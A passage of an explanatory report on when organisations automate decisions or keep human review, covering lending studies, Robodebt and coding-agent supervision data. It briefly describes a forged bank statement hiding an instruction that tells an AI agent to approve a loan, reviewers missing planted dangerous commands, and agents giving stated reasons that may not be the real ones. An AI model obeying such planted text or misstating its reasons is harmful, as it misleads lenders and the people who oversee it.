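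Regulation kept people in charge of decisions on risky mortgages between 2013 and 2016, and the FHA partly restored manual underwriting in March 2019. But regulation can't explain the pattern in car lending, where lenders are free to choose their own systems. Fear of legal trouble may even encourage automation. After the 2016 change, lending to low-score borrowers rose 16 percent at banks and 11 percent at other mortgage lenders. Gao and colleagues think banks had worried more than other lenders about government action over bad loans, and felt safer when a borrower had passed the government's own scorecard.

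Regulators' choice of risk measure can also determine who gets a human review. From January 2027, FHA lenders will be able to submit scores from more than one credit-scoring model, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. If any submitted score leads to a "Refer" result, a person will have to review the application. The same borrower could therefore get a human review at one lender but not at another, depending on which scores each lender submits.

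Some of the remaining variation looks like habit or company preference. Since February 2025, Carrington Mortgage Services has required FHA loans that come through outside brokers to meet manual underwriting standards if the borrower's score is 640 or less, even when software has accepted the loan. *FHA Overlays* (2026), another mortgage lender's rule sheet, takes the opposite approach and allows manual underwriting only for scores of 620 or more, so borrowers with scores from 580 to 619 can get a loan only if the software approves them.

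The stable automation rates and round-number cut-offs in car lending also suggest that lenders do not constantly reconsider whether a person should decide. But mortgage lenders responded quickly when the FHA changed its rule in 2016. Within two months, the share of low-score borrowers' loans with high debt ratios had risen from 8 or 9 percent to 23 percent. Over the following year, lenders that had already made such loans under the old rule accounted for 81 percent of them.

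## How does experience change the willingness to automate?

American car lenders automated about the same share of their loans in 2022 as in 2018, despite four more years of experience with their software. But at the large bank where managers reviewed scorecard ratings, they changed the ratings less over time. Experience can make lenders more or less willing to automate because it includes several kinds of learning. A lender learns how its software behaves, its analysts get better at judging applicants, and everyone sees how earlier decisions turned out.

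A simple condition keeps these effects apart. Suppose a lender expects to earn *S* on an application if software decides it and *H* if an analyst does, before paying her. A review costs *c*, and the lender puts a value *v* on keeping the decision in human hands. It will automate if

*S* > *H* − *c* + *v*

Let *S* be $600, *H* $640, *c* $50 and *v* zero. The analyst is worth $590 after her pay, so the lender automates. If practice raises *H* to $660, she is worth $610 and the lender keeps her. If the software then performs well and the lender raises its estimate of *S* to $620, the lender automates. Past outcomes can change either estimate, depending on who made the decisions.

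### Building manual experience into software

In the mid-1990s, the two big government-sponsored buyers of American mortgages automated underwriting in different ways. Fannie Mae's early system applied the rules that human underwriters already followed. Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, used new rules based on statistical analysis of past loans.

Suppose the manual rules reject anyone whose debt payments exceed 36 percent of income. Software that copies the rules will reject an applicant at 38 percent, just as an underwriter would. A statistical system might accept the same applicant if it finds that borrowers at 38 percent rarely default when they have large savings and have never missed a payment.

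Lenders come to trust the two approaches in different ways. An underwriter can check software that copies her rules by working through the same files herself. If the answers differ, either she or the software has made a mistake, and a few hundred files might be enough to convince her that it works. But such software can't predict better than the rules do, though it may apply them faster and more consistently. A statistical system can improve on the rules only where it disagrees with them, so agreement with underwriters is a poor test of it. The lender has to wait to find out which borrowers repay, and in the meantime some approvals may look like errors to an experienced underwriter.

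Small-business lenders began using statistical scoring at about the same time. Berger, Frame and Miller (2002) explain in *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* that bankers had thought these loans too varied to score, until credit analysts found that an owner's personal credit history predicts well whether the business will repay. In 1995, Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO score, introduced its first small-business model, built from more than 5,000 applications that 17 large banks had received over five years. A bank that had never scored a small business could now buy a score based on other banks' experience.

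### What banks did with the scores

In January 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta telephoned the lead banks of 190 of the 200 largest American banking organisations to ask whether and how they used small-business credit scoring. Ninety-nine banks responded. Berger and colleagues matched the responses to records of individual loans from 1995 to 1997, which were available for about 50 of the banks each year.

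The researchers counted each bank in each year as one observation, or bank-year. For loans under $100,000, banks had adopted scoring in 70 of 152 bank-years. In 37 of those 70, or about 53 percent, the bank used the scores to approve or reject applicants automatically. For loans between $100,000 and $250,000, the figure was only 3 of 49, all from one bank. So banks with the same technology and years of practice still kept people in charge of the larger loans, where there is more to gain from a review.

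Berger and colleagues also distinguish banks that relied on "rules" from those that used "discretion". A pure rules bank bought its scores from outside, used them to set loan terms and let them decide applications. A pure discretion bank did none of these things and treated the score as one more piece of information for its staff. The table shows the estimated effect of three years' experience with scoring on loans under $100,000, compared with banks that did not use scoring.

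| | Rules banks | Discretion banks |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans as a share of the bank's assets | Higher, by about as much as the average bank's whole share | No detectable change |
| Interest rate above Treasury securities | 0.37 percentage points higher | 1.99 percentage points higher |
| Riskiness of the loans | Higher | Lower |

The researchers think rules banks used scoring to cut costs, which made it worthwhile to lend to riskier businesses they would previously have refused. Discretion banks paid for the scores on top of their usual work, which was expensive. They seem to have charged borrowers for it, but they chose safer loans.

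### Two learning curves

Berger and colleagues looked for learning both within a bank and across the industry. To test for learning within a bank, they compared banks in 1997 by how long each had used scoring. The estimates imply that a bank's share of small loans was 24 percent above the average after one year of scoring, 37 percent after two and 49 percent after three. Banks that had used scoring for longer also had riskier loans.

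To study learning across the industry, the researchers compared scoring banks with other banks in each year. Scoring banks charged 0.25 percentage points less than other banks in 1995, 0.08 points more in 1996 and 0.32 points more in 1997. Banks may have first passed on some of their savings to borrowers they would have accepted anyway, and later used scoring to reach riskier borrowers who paid more. But few banks had much experience in 1995, so the researchers could not separate what the industry learned from what each bank learned by itself.

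The study measures how experience with scoring changed lending, but not whether that experience caused banks to automate. A bank could make twice as many small loans with its staff still deciding every one. The survey recorded when each bank adopted scoring, but apparently not when it first used scores to decide loans without staff review, so the data can't show whether banks first used scores as advice and gradually came to trust them more.

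Even the learning curves may partly reflect which banks adopted early. A bank with three years' experience in 1997 had started in about 1994, before Fair, Isaac sold its first small-business model. Such a bank had presumably built its own model or found another supplier, and may have been more interested in small-business lending from the start. The comparison of loan shares also covers only 41 banks.

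Automation may also stop a lender from learning how to do without it. Berger and colleagues assume that banks which adopt scoring tend to keep it, and suggest that a bank may then drop an older method because too few loans still need it. The method most likely to be dropped is relationship lending, in which an officer gets to know a business over time. In terms of the condition above, the bank keeps improving its estimate of *S*, while the officers that *H* describes get less and less practice.

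### Investors who can switch to automatic

Peer-to-peer lending websites let individuals lend small sums to strangers. An investor can pick loans herself or switch on a tool that picks them for her. Since the same person can use both methods, researchers can use these sites to study what makes someone hand over a decision to an automated tool.

In *Automatic versus manual investing*, Kaawach, Kowalewski and Talavera (2024) found that investors at a leading platform were more inclined to switch to automatic investing if they had experienced fewer defaults while choosing for themselves. The researchers connect this with inattention, the speed of decisions, willingness to delegate, and experience. For example, an investor whose loans are all being repaid may lose interest in choosing them.

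Experienced investors, however, were more likely to keep choosing for themselves, even after defaults. Kaawach and colleagues suggest that they may have blamed their own mistakes rather than the manual method. An investor who thinks "I should have noticed that the borrower had just changed jobs" expects to do better next time, so a default can raise her estimate of *H* when perhaps it should lower it.

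The number of defaults among a few loans is weak evidence of an investor's skill. Suppose 1,000 equally good investors each choose 20 loans, and every loan has a 5 percent risk of default. About 358 of them will have no defaults, and about 75 will have three or more. The difference is due to chance, so investors in either group would be wrong to take their results as a sign of how skilled they are.

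*Automatic vs Manual Investing* (2023), an earlier discussion paper by the same three economists, described the opposite role for performance. Its abstract reported that investors with poorly performing loan portfolios were more likely to switch, and that good performers who paid close attention tended to rely on themselves. The paper went through peer review before publication, but neither abstract explains why the description changed.

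The two statements could both be true if they use different measures of performance. Suppose one investor makes 100 safe loans of $100 at 5 percent interest, and one borrower defaults without paying anything. She earns $395. Another makes 100 risky loans of the same size at 15 percent and earns $925 despite five such defaults. If the first investor then switches to the automatic tool, she will have done better than the second on defaults but worse on returns. The result may also have changed when the researchers revised their analysis. Either way, the published finding is a weak basis for predicting whether a lender's own results will make it more or less willing to automate.

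Investors with bad results can also leave the site. If many did, the investors left to switch would mostly be those with fewer defaults. A bank can't leave as easily, since it can hardly give up lending after a bad year.

### Wanting to keep the decision

So far we have assumed that *v*, the value of keeping a decision, is zero. The experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, which found people readier to delegate to an AI than to another person, suggest that it is often well above zero. Participants made hiring decisions in one experiment and forecasts in the other, with money at stake. Each person could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. They delegated too little to both, even when the researchers told them that both outperformed them.

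People were less happy to let another person decide than to let AI decide, so the researchers suggest that a general wish for autonomy explains more of the reluctance than distrust of machines does. This would limit how far good experience with software can increase the willingness to automate. With *v* at $30, the analyst in the first example is worth $620 to someone who likes to keep the decision, so software worth $600 is no longer good enough, even if it is proven to earn that much.

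The experiments don't quite isolate a desire for autonomy, though. Participants who overrated their own ability would also have refused both kinds of help, and they may not have believed what the researchers told them about performance. Seeing their results might reduce people's overconfidence without reducing their wish to be in charge.

The distinction matters less when one person chooses to automate and another gives up the decision. A bank's managers may care little whether an analyst enjoys using her judgement, so they may automate decisions that she never would. If her cooperation matters, the bank could let her keep part of the decision, as the trade-credit service did when it gave lenders a slider to adjust its recommended credit limits.

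### Letting a coding agent run

Coding agents provide unusually detailed records of how supervision changes with use. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits software and runs commands for the user. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

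Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. Those with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns (the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

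Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas those who let the agent run have to step in while it is working. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and intervening. However, the rise in interruptions is only partial evidence of careful watching. In a sample of interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

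It can be reasonable to trust a system more after a good record, but a few weeks without problems provide much more evidence about common mistakes than about rare ones. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent makes a harmful error in 1 percent of its actions or in 5 percent. After 100 actions without harm, she can be about 98 percent sure that the lower rate is right. If the two possibilities were instead one disaster in 1,000 actions or one in 10,000, the same 100 harmless actions should raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50 to about 52 percent.

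### Could selection explain the figures?

The figures for Claude Code could arise without any user becoming more trusting. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 dislike approving every step and always use automatic approval, while the other 80 never use it. If all 20 complete 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of automatic sessions rises from 20 to 40 percent. The increase comes entirely from users who never used automatic approval leaving.

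Something like this is plausible because the experienced users were an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such heavy users probably already differed from the rest on their first day. The study compares accounts with different amounts of use, and the published post does not report whether the same people's behaviour changed as they gained experience.

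A survey suggests that people have large, lasting differences in their willingness to automate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. The other 70 percent may partly reflect measurement error and developers trusting an agent with some tasks but not others. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so it can't show whether the cautious developers had always been cautious.

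Users may also have changed their behaviour for reasons other than growing trust. Manual approval was the default, so everyone began with it, and people may have taken a while to discover automatic approval. For the automatic share to rise from 20 to 40 percent, only one in four of the remaining users had to change the setting and leave it changed. The agent itself may have improved between a user's first session and their 750th. Anthropic mentions the default, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

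Comparing Anthropic's own staff over time reduces this problem, since they did not sign up and then stop using the agent as customers do. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But better models could explain both changes, and Anthropic does not say that the same employees used the agent throughout.

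Selection could therefore explain some or all of the rise in automatic approval. The figures are good evidence that heavy users supervise differently. To find out whether use makes people more willing to automate, Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts over time and, ideally, randomly assign different defaults to new users.

### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

Expertise in a task seems to make people delegate more to a coding agent, whereas experienced investors kept choosing loans themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An instruction from an apparent expert at the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for a novice.

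Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9 percent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.41 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures. The rating may also exaggerate the link, because Claude judged users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by how precisely they framed their instructions, and a precise instruction can keep an agent working longer regardless of the user's expertise.

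The two kinds of delegation may leave people with different amounts of control, which would explain the contrast with the investors. In a typical session, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. An expert can describe the result she wants, leave the details to the agent and recognise a bad answer, but an investor who switches to automatic gives up the choice she believes she is good at making.

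Knowing about past failures does not reliably make people more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The finding may not apply to people who have suffered an incident themselves.

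### Tired reviewers and new defaults

People can become worse at reviewing an automated system's actions as they review more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6 percent of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

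In the lending condition, *d* is the share of bad cases that a reviewer catches. If *d* falls from 17 to 5 percent and a review still takes as long, the possible loss must be more than three times as large for the review to be worth doing, even if the reviewer never blocks a harmless action. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Testers who reached 50 requests might also have been the ones who clicked through quickly all along. But ordinary users approved 97 percent of requests, so they get plenty of practice at approving.

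Anthropic has since changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in a mode where a second piece of software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's evidence for the change comes from its own tests and tests by outside firms, including one it commissioned. However, the company chose what to publish, and it benefits if people can leave the agent running longer.

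The February figures therefore describe a setup that most new users on these plans no longer see. Beginners now start with automatic checks because of what Anthropic learned from other people's sessions, much as a bank in 1995 could buy a score based on other banks' loans. Experienced users could even end up automating less than beginners, if the people who switch back to manual approval are mostly those who have used the agent long enough to know when they want it.

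## When do organisations bring human review back?

Under the previous section's condition, a lender automates when the software's expected earnings, *S*, exceed an analyst's value to the lender minus her pay. The lender should bring people back if *S* falls far enough, or if its reviewers become better or cheaper. A Chinese small-business lender did so in mid-2023, after its software had begun to reject too many applicants.

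### A cap on interest rates

Chen and colleagues studied this company, which is based in Zhejiang province and lends each borrower about 160,000 yuan on average. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers decided every application, using both financial data and soft information such as a business's reputation. From 2021 to mid-2023, a machine-learning model decided them all. Since then, the model has made recommendations and a loan officer has made the final decision.

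The company changed course because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates. A cap lowers the break-even risk, which is the default risk above which a lender should reject an applicant. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of 100,000 yuan, loses 60,000 if the borrower defaults, and pays nothing for its funds. At 24 percent interest, it breaks even at a default risk of 24 / (24 + 60), or 28.6 percent. If regulators cap the rate at 15 percent, the break-even risk falls to 20 percent. The software should then reject an applicant with a 25 percent risk whom it would previously have approved.

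Officers can recover some of this lost business. In the earlier worked example, they catch 40 percent of future defaulters and wrongly reject 5 percent of good payers. At those rates, reviewing applicants with a 25 percent risk of default would earn the lender about 1,690 yuan per application before the officers' pay, compared with nothing if it rejected them all.

On these numbers, though, a review would have been worth even more before the cap, at 5,100 yuan per application, so the company may have had good reason to employ officers all along. The cap made rejections so common that they held back the company's growth, which managers could hardly miss.

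The lender brought human review back in a different form. The officers were new hires, and they start from a report by the AI. The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. Before deciding, an officer spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer, a colleague who handles the application.

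### What the officers added

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had advised rejecting 61 percent of them, or about 11,000 loans. The officers also lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates (14.5 percent on average, against the AI's 18.2) and for longer.

The researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. On average, the officers' decisions earned less, by about 0.5 percent of the amount borrowed. But the median difference was almost zero, and the officers' decisions earned more on 52 percent of loans.

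An example from the study shows how the researchers estimated the AI's profit. An officer approved a credit line of 200,000 yuan at 13.8 percent, and the borrower drew 100,000. The AI had recommended a line of 100,000 at 15.8 percent. Because the AI's line was half as large, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid half as much on each date, with interest at the AI's rate. The actual loan earned 5,933 yuan in present value, and the hypothetical one would have earned 3,491. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4 percent of the amount borrowed.

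If the same borrower had defaulted at once and the lender had recovered half its money, the actual loan would have lost 50,000 yuan and the AI's smaller loan 25,000. The officer's contribution would then have been minus 25 percent, and it would take about ten successes like the first loan to make up for that. Officers usually lent more than the AI would have, which brings a modest gain if the borrower repays and a large loss if not. This probably explains why their average contribution is negative even though they did better on slightly more than half the loans.

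The estimate has a serious weakness for loans that the AI advised rejecting, because it compares the officer's result with what the same loan would have earned on the AI's terms. Suppose an officer approves one of these loans and it earns 5,000 yuan on 100,000. If the AI's higher interest rate would have earned 7,000, the method counts the officer's decision as a loss of 2 percent. But if the company had followed the AI's advice, it would have earned nothing from this borrower, though it could have lent the money to someone else. The method can also hide the harm an officer does. If the borrower defaults at once and the AI's terms specified the same amount, the loss is the same on either set of terms, so approving the loan appears to have done no harm.

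Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis assuming that the company would have rejected these applicants and lent the money to other borrowers at the average interest rate on recent loans, and reached the same conclusions about when officers help. But the calculation they describe changes only the interest rate, so the alternative loan apparently defaults whenever the actual borrower did. The minus 0.5 percent figure comes from the main method, which compares two sets of loan terms, so it can't show whether the company would have made more money by letting the AI decide.

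Even as a comparison of terms, it may favour the AI. The researchers acknowledge that borrowers might not have accepted the AI's highest rates, and the company could not have charged any that exceeded the cap. The data also exclude applicants whom the officers turned down, so they leave out any bad loans the officers prevented and any good ones they missed.

### When the officers helped

The study is more informative about the differences between loans. Officers had to explain each decision in writing, so the researchers could search their comments for soft information. One officer noted that an applicant had a court case pending but was the plaintiff. Another noted that an applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest.

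Each row of the table compares loans that fit the description with loans that don't. The figures are the differences in the officers' contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount borrowed.

| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Comment is unusually long | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
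| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.1 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Rate is no higher than the customer officer suggested | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Officer is behind on approvals that day | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Officer has little recent experience of the industry | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Approval comes in the half-hour before dinner | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

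Soft information helped most when officers overruled the AI's recommendation to reject a loan. The benefit from an explained lawsuit was about 1.1 points on those loans, but was not detectable when the AI had also recommended approval. This makes sense if the AI has data showing only that a lawsuit exists, while the officer can find out what it is about.

Personal ties had the opposite effect. The results suggest that favouritism towards borrowers from an officer's home province outweighed any advantage from knowing more about them. Approval targets also seem to have done harm. The company displays its officers' progress on a large screen in their meeting room, and 55 percent of loans came from officers who were behind the recent average for that time of day.

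The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Officers contributed less during the busiest hours and just before dinner, but neither effect was detectable when the researchers analysed all the circumstances together. That combined analysis explained only about 3 percent of the variation between loans, so a company could not use these factors to predict reliably which decisions would turn out badly.

The largest effect in the table, that of having other loans, may have little to do with how officers think. Officers generally lent more than the AI recommended, and if borrowers with several debts default more often, lending them more would reduce profit however carefully officers read their files. Chen and colleagues instead treat these borrowers as complex cases that strain an officer's attention.

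### Rewarding officers for good loans

Until July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its officers, who received a salary and a bonus. It then began evaluating them on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months, giving the two measures equal weight.

The last two columns of the table show what changed after July. Soft information in the comments added more to profit, and the harm from hometown ties became too small to detect. Being behind on approvals did more harm, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation. Officers also did worse with indebted borrowers and unfamiliar industries. The researchers suggest that worrying about loan quality made the work more tiring.

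The policy applied to everyone at once, so the study has no comparison group. By the second half of the year, the officers also had six more months of practice. The sample excludes 6,730 loans that had not matured when the researchers collected their data, and this exclusion probably affects later loans more. The changes are consistent with better incentives reducing favouritism, but they don't establish whether the new policy made the company more profitable.

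### Stopping instead of reviewing

A lender that no longer trusts its software can also stop lending. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) examined a platform that connects small American businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak as businesses looked for emergency funding, and applicants' credit quality improved. But by late March, loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of their peak.

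The lenders barely adjusted their terms for businesses that were more exposed to the pandemic, and did not shift credit towards applicants with better scores. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their existing models until they recognised that the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. Banks kept lending. They had relationships with their borrowers and could use soft information to judge how a business was coping.

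An earlier version of the research, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022), gave a different main explanation, that the lenders had run short of money. Online lenders don't take deposits, so they depend on credit lines and on selling their loans to investors, and both can dry up when existing borrowers are likely to default.

Much of the evidence fits either explanation, so it is uncertain how many of the lenders stopped because of their models. A typical lender kept lending at its February level until it suddenly stopped, which could mean that its managers had lost faith in the model or that its funding had run out. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers tended to stop first, but they had both the least reliable predictions and the most vulnerable finances. The comparison with banks doesn't separate the two explanations, because banks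 had deposits as well as soft information. The earlier version also found that cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom less cautious lenders had turned down. This points towards a shortage of funds, though the less cautious lenders may also have had worse models.

Stopping can still be the right response to a failed model. The hypothetical lender from earlier sections earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. Suppose a crisis doubles its applicants' default risk from 10 to 20 percent. Approving everyone would lose $200 per application, while rejecting everyone would lose nothing. Having the usual analysts review applications, at $50 each, would earn $110 per application. If the risk rises to 25 percent, lending would lose about $88 per application even with review, so the lender should stop whether or not it has analysts.

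A lender without analysts has to compare pausing new loans with approving them automatically, because it can switch its software off in a day but needs much longer to hire and train people. Even car lenders that already employed analysts made only a limited return to manual review in the pandemic. The comparison omits a drawback of pausing, which is that the lender learns nothing about how new borrowers repay in the changed conditions and so has less evidence for deciding when to start again.

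### Australia's automated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a faulty rule mostly harms people outside the organisation using it. The scheme began in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people suspected of under-reporting their earnings. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted the person, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers, then decided whether there was a debt. Robodebt removed this check. According to the Royal Commission's account, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, recipients instead had to supply details that contradicted the government's figure, or a debt was automatically raised against them.

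That figure was often an average. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, the system treated this as under-reporting.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The system averages her annual pay of A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of earnings in each of the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

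She could correct the error with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and people may not keep payslips that long. If she could not disprove the figure, the system treated it as true. An officer who only checked the arithmetic would have reached the same wrong answer. The old check was useful because officers could find out what people had actually earned each fortnight.

Keeping this check at the new scale would have been expensive. If each case took an officer two hours, 20,000 cases a week would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff. But the agency could have had officers fully investigate a random 200 of each week's cases. If only one case in twenty was wrong, they would have found about ten errors a week.

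Lack of information was not the main obstacle, because the Department of Social Services had advised before the scheme's approval that the proposed averaging was unlawful. The proposal that went to ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. After public criticism, the agency running the scheme paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. That April, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

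The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. Deanna Amato, a recipient, also brought a case in which the judge ordered, with the parties' consent, that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The government announced it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, cancel earlier demands that relied on averaging, and repay the money it had wrongly collected.

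The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described "removing the human element" as a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. It recommended a clear way for people to seek review, plain explanations of how the automation works, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts, but it did not recommend that a person examine every automated decision. It also called for the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

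### Who notices, and who pays

These cases had different triggers. The Chinese lender faced a new constraint, the online lenders faced new economic conditions, and complaints and legal challenges exposed the error in Robodebt. Only the Chinese lender responded by having a person decide every case.

Organisations are also likely to act on some triggers faster than others. A lender can see its rejection rate every day, and it loses business if it rejects too many applicants. A change in economic conditions is harder to interpret because defaults take months to appear, but the lender expects to bear the losses, so it has reason to act before they arrive. The online lenders stopped within weeks. Robodebt continued, apart from the pause, for almost three years after the public criticism of late 2016, and a wrongly calculated debt looked like money recovered until somebody disproved it.

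Complaints are also a poor way of detecting a faulty rule, because each person sees only her own case. If an official corrects one person's debt, the complaint is resolved but the rule stays in place. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise important legal or policy questions and referring them to senior officials, who can change the rule. A lender that wrongly rejects good applicants may hear even less about its mistakes, because those applicants can borrow elsewhere. Unless the law gives applicants a right to review, the lender may never find out.

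An organisation that has kept some experienced reviewers can respond to any of these triggers by widening its review band, but one that has kept none must first rebuild the skill. Chen and colleagues excluded the Chinese lender's loans from the second half of 2023 because its new officers probably still needed time to learn to work with the AI's recommendations.

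## How does delegating to an AI agent differ from delegating to a scoring rule?

A scoring rule decides only whether to lend to each applicant. An AI agent can also do the work that leads up to that decision, including choosing what to check, whom to contact and when to stop looking. An organisation that uses an agent therefore relies on many small choices that nobody specified in advance.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, the set of decisions it may make, from its autonomy, how independently it makes them. An organisation can grant one without the other. A scoring rule that approves thousands of car loans has a lot of authority but no autonomy, because the formula fixes every step. An agent that collects documents for an analyst may have a lot of autonomy without any authority to lend.

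Giving an AI agent more autonomy doesn't necessarily lead to better results. Trumpler and colleagues simulated a supply chain in which AI agents managed stock, and found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. Autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and hurt those closest.

### One loan file, three systems

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for $20,000 to buy a van. She reports an income of $60,000, but her bank statement for March is missing, and a public register lists a court case under her name.

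A scoring rule adds up points for the facts recorded about the plumber. The court case counts only if the form has a box for it, and the missing statement triggers a referral. A learned model might estimate her risk of default at 7 percent from how past borrowers with gaps in their files and listed lawsuits repaid, but it too uses only the facts already in the file. An agent could ask her for the March statement, look up the court case, find that she is suing a customer who never paid her, and approve the loan. It could also approve the loan without checking anything, or ask her for six more documents.

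| | Scoring rule | Learned model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the lender delegate? | Adding up points and applying cut-offs | Also how much each fact counts | Also which facts to look for and what to do next |
| Can it list the behaviour in advance? | Yes | No, but every answer is a number | No |
| Do equal files get equal answers? | Yes | Yes, while the model stays fixed | Not always |
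| Are the stated reasons the real ones? | Yes, they are the points lost | Roughly, as a summary of a long calculation | Not necessarily |
| How do errors spread? | To everyone on the wrong side of a cut-off | To applicants unlike those in the past data | From step to step, and across organisations that use the same system |
| How can outsiders game it? | By learning which facts earn points | By trying different combinations of facts | Also through wording, planted instructions and repeat applications |

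Trumpler and colleagues explain that traditional automation follows a workflow that somebody designed beforehand, while agents build and revise their plans as they work. A lender's scorecard with eight facts and five possible answers to each has 390,625 possible applications. A computer can score them all, so the lender can see every result the rule could produce. A learned model that uses 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try, but its output is always a single probability. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps could follow about 10 trillion sequences, not counting the messages it might write.

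If the rule rejects the plumber, the lender can tell her that it did so because she lost 30 points for two missed payments and finished 10 points short. An agent might write that her income was too unstable. This could be true, but the agent generates its explanation as more text, which may not describe what led to the rejection. The lender can test this explanation by giving the agent a copy of the file with a steady income and everything else the same. If the agent still rejects her, unstable income was not the deciding reason.

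Errors can also build up within a single case. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 82 percent of the time. Some of these errors will be harmless, and the agent may catch others. But if it misreads a payslip at the start, it might therefore skip the check that would have exposed the mistake.

Applicants have more ways to influence an agent because it reads what they send. A forged bank statement could include an instruction in tiny text to approve the loan. A scoring rule would never process that instruction. The rule's rigidity can also encourage applicants to answer honestly, and a lender loses this advantage if its agent does whatever seems best in each case.

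### Equal cases, different answers

Most current agents run on a language model, a model trained to produce text one piece at a time. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent one such model the same request three times and got two different actions. They had set it to pick the most likely piece of text at each step, which should have removed the randomness. Tiny rounding differences when computer chips process requests can be enough to change the answer.

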